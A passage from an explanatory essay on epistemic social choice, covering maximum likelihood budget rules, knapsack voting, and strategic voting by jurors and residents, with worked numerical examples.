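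To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues ran another test in which the budget was always half the expected total cost. Most rules still did worse as the cost ratio rose from 1 to 10, but the decline seemed to level off as the ratio approached 10. They conjecture that performance falls both because costs differ more and because the budget shrinks relative to the most expensive project.

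## Which budget rules can be read as statistical estimates

Convergence theorems describe what happens as an electorate grows, but a city has only one set of ballots. It could use maximum likelihood estimation to choose the affordable set of projects that, if it were the best one, would make those ballots most probable. Rey and Endriss (2023), in *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*, assume that one affordable set is objectively the best and that each approval ballot is an independent, imperfect sign of which set it is. For each of eleven budget rules, they ask whether any noise model would make the rule the maximum likelihood estimator.

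Voters might partly foresee some facts about a project, such as whether people will use new compost bins or whether a speed camera will reduce accidents. Rey and Endriss (2025) say that for public budgets the statistical approach should supplement judgements about fairness, not replace them. They consider it less controversial when applied to referees' predictions of the impact of research proposals.

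### Pooling the ballots of two districts

The pooling test that Conitzer and Sandholm used on the single transferable vote also works for budget rules. If a rule funds the same set of projects in each of two districts but a different set when the city pools their ballots, the rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model.

The method of equal shares fails this test when the budget is 2 and two projects, p1 and p2, cost 1 each. In the north, one voter approves only p1 and another approves only p2. Each starts with 1 and buys the project they approve, so the rule funds both. In the south, two voters approve both projects. They also start with 1 each and share the cost of both.

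When the city pools the ballots, the four voters start with ½ each. Each project has three supporters, who together hold 1½, so the rule can fund either. Suppose it funds p1 and charges each supporter ⅓. The voter who approves only p2 still has ½, and the two who approve both have ⅙ each. Together, p2's supporters have ⅚, which is less than its cost of 1. The other ⅙ is left with the voter who approves only p1 and has nothing else to spend it on.

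A second stage would fund p2 here, so this example doesn't rule out the completed versions of equal shares. A larger one does, at least when greedy approval completes the rule. Suppose four projects cost 1 each, the budget is 3, and nine northern voters cast these ballots:

| Number of voters | Projects they approve |
|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c |
| 1 | a, b |
| 3 | d |

Each of the nine voters starts with ⅓. The six who support a and b spend all their money on those two projects, and the other three have exactly enough to fund d. The south has a single voter, who approves a, b and d and buys all three. In the pooled vote, everyone starts with 0.3. After the rule funds a and b, d's supporters have only 0.91 left in total, and d costs 1. The second stage then funds c, because c has five approvals and d has four.

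Rey and Endriss prove that Phragmén's rule also fails when all costs are equal. Their example has four projects, enough money for three, and two groups of five voters. Each group separately funds p1, p3 and p4. When the groups vote together, p2 replaces p4, although p4 has six approvals and p2 has four. When the rule has funded p3 and p1, p2's supporters have saved 0.62 in total and p4's have saved 0.36, so p2's supporters reach the price first.

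For greedy approval, the rule most cities use, the test needs unequal costs. The budget in the following example is 4.

| Project | Cost | Approvals, north | Approvals, south | Pooled approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| p2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| p3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

In the north, the rule funds p1, skips p3 because only 2 remains in the budget, and then funds p2. In the south, it funds the same two projects in the opposite order. When the ballots are pooled, it funds p3, and the remaining 1 is too little to fund another project.

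The trouble comes from how greedy approval spends leftover money. Suppose each district has 20 voters, who approve each project in the best set with probability 0.6 and any other project with probability 0.3. Rey and Endriss offer this as a natural noise model. Adding a project to the supposed best set then multiplies the probability of the ballots by 2 for each voter who approves it and by 4/7 for each voter who doesn't, so it makes the ballots more probable only if more than about 45% of voters approve the project. The affordable set that makes the ballots most probable is p1 alone in the north, p2 alone in the south and p3 alone in the pooled vote. Because the two districts disagree, the pooled result contradicts neither. Greedy approval makes them appear to agree because it also funds a project in each district that only one of the 20 voters approved.

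### Rules that maximise satisfaction

Another family of rules scores each affordable set of projects by how much the voters like it. A voter's satisfaction can be the number of funded projects they approve, or the total cost of those projects. *Utilitarian* rules add the voters' satisfactions together, while *Nash* rules multiply them, which favours sets that leave no voter with very little satisfaction.

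Rey and Endriss show that these rules pass the pooling test, because a set that scores highest in both districts also scores highest overall, but that they aren't maximum likelihood estimators in general. For example, with two projects of cost 1 and a budget of 2, we can compare how much a single voter likes two of the affordable sets.

| Ballot | Satisfaction if the city funds p1 | Satisfaction if it funds both |
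|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 |
| p1 only | 1 | 1 |
| p2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both projects | 1 | 2 |

With one voter, the utilitarian and Nash rules both choose sets using these numbers. If either rule always returned the likeliest set, the first two ballots would have to be equally probable whether the best set was p1 alone or both projects, and the last two would have to be more probable if it was both. This is impossible because the probabilities of the four possible ballots must add up to 1 in either case. Greedy approval has the same problem in this example, because it funds both projects whatever the ballots are.

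The contradiction arises because adding a project never reduces anyone's satisfaction. It disappears if all projects cost the same and the best set is known to use the whole budget, since all possible answers then contain the same number of projects. In that case, greedy approval and the utilitarian rules are maximum likelihood estimators if a ballot's probability doubles with each correct project on it. This is equivalent to voters approving each correct project with probability 2/3 and each other project with probability 1/2. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020) prove the same result in *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* for voters who judge every project correctly with the same probability, which must be above 1/2. Assuming that the best set uses the whole budget is a real restriction, however, because a city with money for four projects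 may have only two on the ballot that are worth building.

*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) gives a general condition that explains these results. A rule is a maximum likelihood estimator exactly when each ballot gives each outcome a score S, the rule chooses the outcome with the highest total score, and the sum of exp(S) over all possible ballots is the same for every outcome. Dividing exp(S) by this sum gives the probability of a ballot under each outcome. If the sums differ between outcomes, the division can change which outcome is most likely.

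In the doubling model, the sum is 2^m · (3/2)^k for a ballot of m projects and a best set of k. A set's likelihood should therefore be divided by 3/2 per voter for each project it contains, but the utilitarian rules leave out this penalty. One could still defend them by assuming, before seeing the votes, that larger sets are much more likely to be the best. With 100 voters, each extra project would have to make a set (3/2)^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times as likely. This assumption is hard to justify as a belief about the projects, because it changes with turnout.

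Rey and Endriss leave open whether proportional rules fail for some deeper reason, and Pivato's condition also bears on this question. Proportional approval voting, which was not among the eleven rules they examined, meets the condition when all projects cost the same and the size of the best set is known, because the sum then depends only on how many projects the set contains. At least in that case, fairness towards minorities is compatible with maximum likelihood.

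### Dividing by the cost of the chosen set

A small change turns the Nash rule into a maximum likelihood estimator even when costs differ. Rey and Endriss divide each voter's satisfaction by the total cost of the chosen set, so it becomes the share of the spending that the voter approves. The rule then maximises the product of these shares. The matching noise model, for a ballot A and a best set T, is

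probability of A = c(A ∩ T) / (2^(m − 1) · c(T)),

where c is total cost and A ∩ T contains the correct projects on the ballot. Each project appears on half of the 2^m possible ballots, so adding c(A ∩ T) over all of them gives 2^(m − 1) · c(T). The division thus makes the probabilities add up to 1 for every T. Multiplying them over all voters gives the product that the rule maximises, apart from a constant. The same proof works if the rule counts projects instead of their costs.

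| Rule | Equal costs, best set fills the budget | Equal costs, any affordable set may be best | Costs may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy approval | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Yes | No | No |
| Nash, divided by number or cost | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Phragmén's rule | No | No | No |
| Equal shares alone | Does not apply | No | No |

A "yes" means that some noise model fits the rule. The first column does not apply to rules that may leave affordable projects unfunded. Rey and Endriss leave open whether dividing in this way also lets a noise model fit the utilitarian rules.

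The justification for the noise model is that voters may think harder about expensive projects and so judge them more accurately. Under the formula, a correct project's approval rate is ½ plus half its share of the cost of the best set. If that set consists of a playground costing 1 and a storm drain costing 3, 62.5% of voters approve the playground and 87.5% approve the drain. But a $10,000 project in a best set costing $1 million has an approval rate of 50.5%, while worthless projects have 50%. In Cambridge, where voters could each choose only a few projects, even the most popular project got votes from slightly under half of them, so the ballots there do not fit the model.

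A worse problem, which Rey and Endriss acknowledge, is that the model gives probability zero to a ballot with no correct project on it, so one such ballot rules out a set. In the earlier election with twelve residents and money for four of seven projects, only the set of a, e, f and g gives every resident at least one project they approved. The rule therefore has to fund that set, although e and g have one supporter each. If a thirteenth resident approved only d, every affordable set would score zero and the rule could not choose between them.

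The rule also tends to leave money unspent. Suppose projects x, y and z cost the same and the city can afford all three. One voter approves x and y, and another approves x and z. Funding x alone gives each voter a share of 1, while funding all three gives each a share of ⅔. Leaving the rest unspent would suit people who prefer saving public money to spending it on projects they don't approve. Rey and Endriss recommend the rule only in very specific circumstances, which seems right given how much depends on an unrealistic noise model.

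### Letting voters divide the money

A more natural noise model works if the city can partly fund projects. In *knapsack voting*, each voter divides the whole budget among the projects, up to a maximum for each. Goel and colleagues' *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* treats each dollar of a project as a separate option, so a voter who gives a project $4 votes for its first four dollars. The city funds the dollars with the most votes until it has spent the budget.

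In their example the budget is $10.

| | Project 1 (up to $5) | Project 2 (up to $5) | Project 3 (up to $10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Voter B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Result | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Exactly ten dollars have at least two votes: three for the first project, five for the second and two for the third.

In the noise model, a ballot's probability is proportional to exp(s), where s is the number of dollars it shares with the best allocation. The probability of all the ballots is then proportional to the exponential of the total number of votes for the dollars in that allocation. The allocation that makes the ballots most probable therefore consists of the dollars with the most votes, which are the dollars the rule funds. This is the doubling model with dollars in place of projects and e in place of 2. The result holds for any project costs because every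 candidate for the best allocation spends exactly the budget. If the city must fund each project in full or not at all, the affordable sets differ in cost and in how many projects they contain, and the penalty for larger sets applies again.

The proof treats dollars as fully interchangeable. Its noise model includes ballots that approve a project's fourth dollar but not its first three, which no voter can cast. Excluding these ballots can change the estimated best allocation. Suppose the budget is $2, either of two projects could use all of it, and 45 of 100 voters give both dollars to the first project while 55 split them evenly. Knapsack voting splits the money. But with the same exponential weights and only the ballots people can cast, these votes are about 80 times as likely if the best allocation gives both dollars to the first project as if it splits them. The theorem therefore supports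 knapsack voting for an idealised ballot, but not quite for the ballot voters actually use.

Goel and colleagues also tried knapsack ballots in real elections. In most of them, people first cast the official vote, choosing up to a fixed number of projects, and could then take part in the experiment. The table gives the average cost of a winning project as a share of the budget.

| Election (2015) | Official ballot | Knapsack ballot |
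|---|---|---|
| New York, District 5 | 18% | 14% |
| New York, District 8 | 20% | 12% |
| Boston | 27% | 18% |
| Cambridge | 15% | 10% |

Voters chose cheaper projects when they had to stay within the budget. The extra effort seems small. In Boston, voters took a median of 70 seconds with the budget limit, compared with 61 on the official ballot, although they had already read about the projects by then. When Boston made knapsack voting its official method in 2016, digital voters took a median of 86 seconds.

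The researchers also asked some voters which of two projects would give the community more benefit per dollar. They scored each voting method by the share of these comparisons that agreed with its outcome minus the share that disagreed, giving expensive projects more weight. In Cambridge, knapsack voting scored 0.40 and the official ballot scored 0.30. In Boston, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, a difference that chance could easily produce, given standard errors of nearly 0.05 on each score. Only 30% of Cambridge voters and 7% of Boston voters completed the knapsack experiment, so those who did may not be typical. These results suggest that the knapsack ballot makes people attend to costs, but they don't test the noise model, and Goel and colleagues don't claim that the chosen projects did more good.

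### Converging without being the best estimate

Phragmén's rule and equal shares completed by greedy approval both fail the pooling test, yet Han and colleagues prove that both find the best set in a large enough electorate when costs are equal. These results are compatible because a convergent rule can give the wrong result on some collections of ballots, as long as the combined probability of those collections shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. Plurality, similarly, can converge without being the best estimate when errors are lopsided.

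The example with nine northern voters is a collection of this kind. Everyone who approves project a also approves b, and nobody who approves either approves d. Han and colleagues assume that a voter's signals about different projects are independent, so a large electorate in their model almost never splits into separate camps like these.

Many rules can also converge under the same noise model. Caragiannis and colleagues call it too strict to insist on maximum likelihood, since each noise model has only one such estimator. For rules that choose a fixed number of projects by adding up scores from the ballots, the 2020 paper by Caragiannis and colleagues proves that a much weaker condition is enough for convergence. The best set must have a higher expected score from one random ballot than any other set. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the best set wins then approaches one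 as the number of ballots grows.

But convergence alone can be a poor reason to choose a rule. One rule funds whichever set of the right size appears most often as a complete ballot. The same paper shows that this rule converges under every noise model in which ballots closer to the best set are more probable. With 20 projects and money for nine, there are 167,960 such sets, more than 16 times the number of people who voted in Cambridge's last cycle. Most sets would appear on no ballot, and the winning set might appear on only a handful.

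A rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator under one noise model and still fail to converge under another. Suppose a city can fund four of eight equally expensive projects, and voters independently approve each of the four good ones with probability 0.6 and each bad one with probability 0.4. About 2.6% of voters, or 26 in 1,000, would approve none of the good projects. Any one of these ballots gives the correct set a score of zero under the rescued Nash rule. With 1,000 voters, every other affordable set would almost certainly score zero too, so they would all tie. Greedy approval would almost certainly fund the four good projects.

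For a city with thousands of voters and projects of equal cost, failing the pooling test is therefore a weak objection to a rule. The failure matters more for a panel of a dozen referees, because convergence doesn't help a group that small, and the panel's choice of rule should depend on how its members are likely to err. The convergence theorem doesn't apply when costs differ, so it can't make up for a rule's failure as an estimator.

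## Would voters report their signals honestly?

So far, every voter has reported their signal honestly. But even voters who all want the best outcome sometimes have a reason not to. A vote matters only if it is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome. A careful voter should therefore ask which vote would be best if theirs were pivotal, and being pivotal is itself evidence about the right answer.

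### A jury split four to four

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a nine-member jury that decides by majority. One juror believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4, so she assumes they have. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she thought, so she votes to acquit.

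This argument is incomplete, because four colleagues also think the defendant is guilty. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and each juror is right with probability 0.6 in either case. The other eight votes then cancel, and her own guilty signal leaves a 60% probability of guilt, the same as if she were deciding alone, so she should vote honestly.

The argument works when the evidence is lopsided. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, give an example about a virus in which 90% of voters receive a warning signal if the risk is high, and 40% do even if it is low. Suppose that a guilty defendant likewise looks guilty to each juror with probability 0.9, and an innocent one does so with probability 0.4. A juror deciding alone on a guilty signal would put the probability of guilt at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. But if the other eight vote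 honestly, about seven of them should vote to convict a guilty defendant and about three an innocent one. A 4–4 split is therefore much more typical of innocence. The odds of guilt become

(0.9/0.4) × ((0.9 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.6))⁴ ≈ 0.044,

which is a probability of about 4%. Whatever her signal, she should vote to acquit.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Honest voting is not a Nash equilibrium for this jury. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, were the first to show that this can happen even when all voters want the same outcome. They concluded that rational choice theory did not yet provide a satisfactory foundation for the claim that majorities always do better than individuals.

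If all nine jurors reasoned this way, they would acquit every defendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reasoning can't be universal, because each juror assumes that the others are honest. Once nobody is, a split reveals nothing. (Acquitting everyone is nevertheless an equilibrium of a weak kind, since no single juror can change a 9–0 verdict.)

Changing the voting rule can make honesty rational again. If this jury needs seven votes to convict, a juror is pivotal when six of the other eight vote to convict. If her signal indicates guilt, there are seven guilty signals and two innocent ones, and the probability of guilt is 89%. If her signal indicates innocence, the count is six to three and the probability is 38%. She should follow her signal in both cases. More generally, when voters are equally competent, honesty is an equilibrium if the rule makes the best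 use of honest votes, because a pivotal voter is deciding whether one more signal should change the verdict.

### Unanimous verdicts

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that strategic voting can undermine the protection that innocent defendants seem to get when all jurors must agree to convict. Under this rule, a larger jury may even convict innocent defendants more often.

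Suppose nine jurors must agree unanimously to convict. Each juror's signal is right with probability 0.7, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a juror has an innocent signal, her vote changes the verdict only when the other eight all vote to convict. If those eight vote according to their signals, there are eight guilty signals against her one innocent signal, which makes the probability of guilt 99.7%, so she should vote to convict despite her own signal.

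Honest voting is therefore not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where all jurors follow the same strategy, those with a guilty signal vote to convict, while those with an innocent signal do so with some probability σ. They will randomise only if both votes are equally good for them, which requires

((0.7 + 0.3σ)/(0.3 + 0.7σ))⁸ = 0.7/0.3.

The solution is σ ≈ 0.77, so most jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote to convict, relying on someone else to object. The table gives the error rates for three jury sizes, along with those under simple majority rule, where honest voting is an equilibrium in this case.

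| Number of jurors | Unanimity: convicts the innocent | Unanimity: acquits the guilty | Simple majority: each kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| No limit | 23% | 47% | 0% |

The figures depend on how the jurors weigh the two errors. If they want to be 90% sure before convicting, a jury of nine convicts only 0.5% of innocent defendants, but it acquits 85% of guilty ones. In either case, adding jurors doesn't remove the errors under unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that under any rule requiring a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, the probabilities of both errors approach zero as the jury grows.

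In their model, a single dissenting vote produces an acquittal and jurors never talk to one another. Real jurors do talk, and in many courts a single dissent produces a mistrial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication to the model, and gives conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each case. Under those conditions, unanimity performs better than any other voting rule. With mistrials, a juror with an innocent signal can no longer assume that everyone else wants to convict, because her vote also matters when everyone else wants to acquit.

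### Why strategic voters can do better than honest ones

Strategic voters can decide well even when honest voting is not an equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, shows that whenever the conclusions of a jury theorem hold under honest voting, they also hold in some equilibrium.

The combination of voters' strategies with the highest expected payoff is an equilibrium. Since all voters want the same thing, a change of strategy that helped one of them would help everyone, but no other combination has a higher expected payoff. This equilibrium does at least as well as honest voting, because honest voting is one of the possible combinations.

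In the jury with lopsided evidence, for example, if two jurors always vote to acquit and the other seven vote honestly, nobody can improve the result by changing strategy. If the jurors can't agree on which two should always acquit, each can instead ignore a guilty signal about 16% of the time, which is also an equilibrium.

| How the nine jurors vote | Guilty: convicts | Innocent: acquits | Average accuracy |
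|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, five votes convict | 99.9% | 73.3% | 86.6% |
| Each ignores 16% of guilty signals, five votes convict | 95.8% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Two always acquit, five votes convict | 97.4% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| All honest, seven votes convict | 94.7% | 97.5% | 96.1% |

In the second and third rows, the jurors ignore evidence and still decide better, because they are correcting for a rule that makes conviction too easy. Changing the rule works best, since the jury then uses all nine signals.

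McLennan's argument proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. The same jury also has an equilibrium in which every juror always votes to acquit. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues rule out such equilibria by letting groups of voters change their strategies together. Nine jurors who always acquit would all gain by agreeing to vote differently, so always acquitting is no longer an equilibrium.

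The paper also allows for conflicting interests. Some voters always want a proposal to pass, some never do, and the rest want it to pass only in certain circumstances. The vote succeeds if it reaches what the paper calls the *informed majority decision*, the outcome that the required share of voters would choose if they knew the facts. For votes on two options, the paper proves that a large electorate almost surely reaches this decision in any equilibrium where no group can gain more than a negligible amount by coordinating. The converse also holds, and such an equilibrium always exists.

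In one of their examples, 20 voters consider strict measures against a virus, which need 60% of the vote to pass. Four voters always want the measures, six never do, and ten want them only if the risk is high. A voter's signal indicates high risk with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If the risk were low and everyone voted according to their signal, the expected vote for the measures would be exactly 60%, so a large electorate would wrongly adopt them about half the time. Suppose instead the committed voters follow their interests, and the other ten vote for the measures whenever their signal indicates high risk and a quarter of the time when it doesn't. The expected vote is then 62.5% if the risk is high and 55% if it is low, so a large enough electorate with the same proportions of voters almost surely decides correctly.

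The result requires voters to know how reliable the signals are and how many people want what, and to be able to agree on strategies in advance, though not to compare signals afterwards. A political party might manage this, but it is hard to imagine the residents of a town working out that they should disregard a quarter of their reassuring signals.

### Honesty for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strategic voting of this kind may be an artefact of the models. Many people can't or won't do the calculations. Others care about the act of voting as well as its result, because they want to be sincere, express an opinion or follow a norm of honesty.

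In a large electorate, even a slight preference for honesty can be enough to make voters report their signals honestly. A strategic vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly, so its expected gain is proportional to the probability of an even split. With 10,001 independent voters, the probability that the other 10,000 split evenly is about one in a thousand if p = 0.51 and less than one in 10^90 if p = 0.6. The satisfaction of voting honestly, however, doesn't depend on the result. Strategic voting is therefore a more serious concern for a committee of nine than for a city, provided that voters dislike misreporting at all.

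This reply doesn't cover every motive. A resident who wants to express support for a neighbourhood may approve its projects regardless of the evidence about their quality. For a jury theorem to apply, the voter has to value reporting the signal itself.

### Two projects and money for one

Earlier work on strategic voting over budgets, including research on knapsack ballots, assumes that voters already know what they prefer. Han and colleagues instead ask whether residents with imperfect signals would report them honestly. They start with two projects, a and b, which cost the same and are each either good or bad. The city can fund only one, and the project with more approvals wins. Suppose a tie goes to a.

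A resident with negative signals about both projects could honestly approve neither, or she could approve b anyway. Her choice changes the result only if the other voters' approvals are tied, and that change matters only if exactly one project is good. So she has to compare the chance of a tie when only a is good with the chance of a tie when only b is good.

Suppose the two approval rates are p₁ and p₂, and there are n other voters. Each of them adds 1 to a's lead with probability p₁(1 − p₂), by approving only a, and subtracts 1 with probability p₂(1 − p₁). Otherwise the lead doesn't change. Applied to this lead, the method that gave the error bound for majority voting yields

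probability of a tie ≤ T^(2n), where T = √(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Han and colleagues prove that the true probability is smaller than this only by a factor that shrinks like 1/√n. T equals 1 when the approval rates are equal and falls as they move apart.

If T is larger when only b is good, a tie in a large electorate is overwhelming evidence for b. The resident with two negative signals should then approve b. If T is larger when only a is good, a resident whose only positive signal is about b should withhold that approval. Honest voting can therefore remain an equilibrium as the electorate grows only if the two values are equal. Writing a₁ and a₀ for a's approval rates when it is good and bad, and b₁ and b₀ for b's, the condition is

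√(a₁b₀) + √((1 − a₁)(1 − b₀)) = √(a₀b₁) + √((1 − a₀)(1 − b₁)).

| Approval rates of a (good, bad) | Approval rates of b (good, bad) | T if only a is good | T if only b is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.864 | 0.980 |

The first row meets the condition because its signals are symmetric: each project's two approval rates add up to 1. In the second row, the expected gap in approval is 50 percentage points if only a is good and 20 points if only b is good. With 100 other voters, a tie is therefore about 80 billion times as likely if only b is good as if only a is. If everyone else is honest, each resident should approve only b, whatever their own signals.

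Honesty isn't guaranteed even in the first row. A tie there is equally likely whether only a or only b is good, so the resident must rely on her own signals and prior beliefs. Two negative signals have probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if only a is good, and 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 if only b is. If those two cases were equally likely beforehand, she should approve b despite her negative signal about it, because a would otherwise win the tie.

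Honest voting is an equilibrium in an example from Han and colleagues, where project a is good with probability 0.8 and project b with probability 0.6. It is then 2.7 times as likely that only a is good as that only b is, which outweighs the voter's two signals. But if b's approval rate when good were 0.66 instead of 0.65, honesty would no longer be an equilibrium among 100 voters. In general, the tables of approval rates that meet the condition form a set of zero volume, so a table chosen at random has probability zero of meeting it.

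### More than two projects

With more projects of equal cost, a vote can be pivotal in many more ways. An extra approval might lift a project past one rival or several, and the project it displaces might be better or worse. Han and colleagues calculate how quickly the probability of each case shrinks as the electorate grows. Honest voting can be an equilibrium in the limit only if the probability of the most likely case in which an extra approval helps shrinks at the same rate as that of the most likely case in which it does harm.

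To test how restrictive this is, they drew 1,000 random tables of approval rates for each of two settings, both with three quality levels.

| Setting | Ways an extra approval could help | Tables that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 projects, 2 funded | 3,159 | 7 of 1,000 |
| 6 projects, 3 funded | 24,543 | 2 of 1,000 |

The condition is only necessary, so honest voting might fail even for these nine tables. But the two rates had to agree to within one part in a hundred million, and accidental near misses would almost never be that close, so these tables probably meet the condition exactly. If so, the condition is slightly less restrictive than it is with two projects.

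The simulation also draws its tables from the whole range of possibilities, including many in which better projects are less popular. With five projects and three quality levels, a table contains 15 approval rates, and only about one random table in 757,000 satisfies quality dominance, so probably none of the 1,000 did. The simulation is therefore little evidence of how often honesty is an equilibrium in the cases where honest voting is known to find the best projects.

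### What strategic voters could do with a budget

Honest voting can work very well without being an equilibrium. In the example with approval rates of 0.80 and 0.40 for one project and 0.60 and 0.30 for the other, 101 honest voters pick the better project more than 99% of the time. A voter can gain by misreporting only when the other 100 voters tie, which happens about 0.1% of the time even when only b is good.

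McLennan's reasoning suggests that strategic voters could do as well as honest ones, although this is an inference that Han and colleagues do not state. In their model, every resident gets the same benefit from a given set of projects, so the combination of strategies with the highest expected welfare is an equilibrium, and it is at least as good as honest voting. With equal costs and quality dominance, honest voting approaches the best possible welfare as the electorate grows, so the best equilibrium must too, under any of the rules that the convergence theorem covers.

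The comparison uses averages over all the combinations of qualities that residents consider possible, whereas performance is defined by the worst case. The average shortfall shrinks to zero, and if a combination has a prior probability of 10%, the shortfall in that case is at most ten times the average. Performance in the best equilibrium therefore also tends to 1, as long as every combination has some fixed positive probability.

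When costs differ, strategic voters might do better than any rule can with honest ballots. With honest ballots, every rule fails because it can't distinguish between two possible worlds, but voters who know the approval rates can. For example, residents with a positive signal about the large project might approve it nine times in ten in world A and half the time in world B.

| Approval rate | World A | World B |
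|---|---|---|
| Good small project | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large project, if good | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Bad small project | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Large project, if bad | 0.36 | 0.15 |

In both worlds, any good small project now has more support than the large one, and a good large project has more support than a bad small one. In a large electorate, greedy approval then funds the small projects if any of them is good, and the large project if it is the only good one. That is the best choice in every case, so performance tends to 1.

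This too is an inference, since Han and colleagues leave strategic voting with unequal costs to future work. It also depends on residents knowing the table of approval rates and coordinating on how often to ignore their own signals. If a city could teach them all this, it could more easily use the table directly.

### When voting takes time and effort

A resident whose vote is almost never pivotal may wonder whether to vote at all. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies this choice for two options. Each resident supports one option and either votes for it or stays at home. The model takes the resident's cost of voting, subtracts any satisfaction from doing a civic duty, and expresses the result as a fraction of what a win is worth to that resident. Residents vote if this fraction is no greater than their perceived chance of being pivotal.

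If residents correctly estimate the chance that their vote will decide the outcome, turnout collapses. With n voters, the probability of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n in an evenly balanced race, and exponentially in any other. In a large town, only people who find voting no burden will vote, and the option with more such supporters wins, even if most residents prefer the other.

Real turnout is much higher, at about 52–62% in US presidential elections over the nine decades to 2005. Meir and Ghalme therefore let residents judge their influence by rules of thumb, based on the expected number of voters, n, and the expected margin as a share of the votes, m. They cite a field experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2020), in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result.

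Suppose that 60% of residents support the better option, with voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another 30% support the worse option and always vote. The remaining 10% also support the worse option, but their costs are spread like the first group's. If everyone with a cost up to 0.6 votes, each option gets votes from 36% of residents. If people with higher costs vote too, the better option pulls ahead, but the race then looks less close, so some of them stay home. When people think their votes matter in a close race of any size, but not in a large race with a clear leader, turnout can settle just above the level that produces a tie.

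The better option's chance of winning then depends on how its expected lead compares with the random variation in the vote count, which is about √n votes. The table shows three rules of thumb, each with an upper limit above 0.6.

| Perceived chance of being pivotal | Expected lead, in votes | The better option wins in a very large town |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(m²√n) | Grows like n^(3/4) | Almost surely |
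| 1/(m√n) | About 1.7 × √n | About 95% of the time |
| 1/(mn) | About 1.7 | Half the time |

In the last row, residents take their influence to be 1 divided by the expected lead in votes. They stop turning out once the better option is more than a vote or two ahead, which leaves the result to chance. The better option wins reliably when turnout responds strongly to the margin relative to its response to the number of voters. (The paper's summary of these cases gives the first and last in the opposite order, but its formula for the size of the lead and its simulations both support the order here.)

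Concern for others can have a similar effect. If residents estimate the chance of a tie correctly but care about the outcome for the whole town, the stakes grow in proportion to its population. Because this is faster than √n, the better option wins almost surely in the equilibrium with high turnout.

Each of these cases also has a second stable equilibrium. If residents expect only the committed 30% to vote, the race doesn't look close, so nobody else thinks their vote would matter, and the worse option wins.
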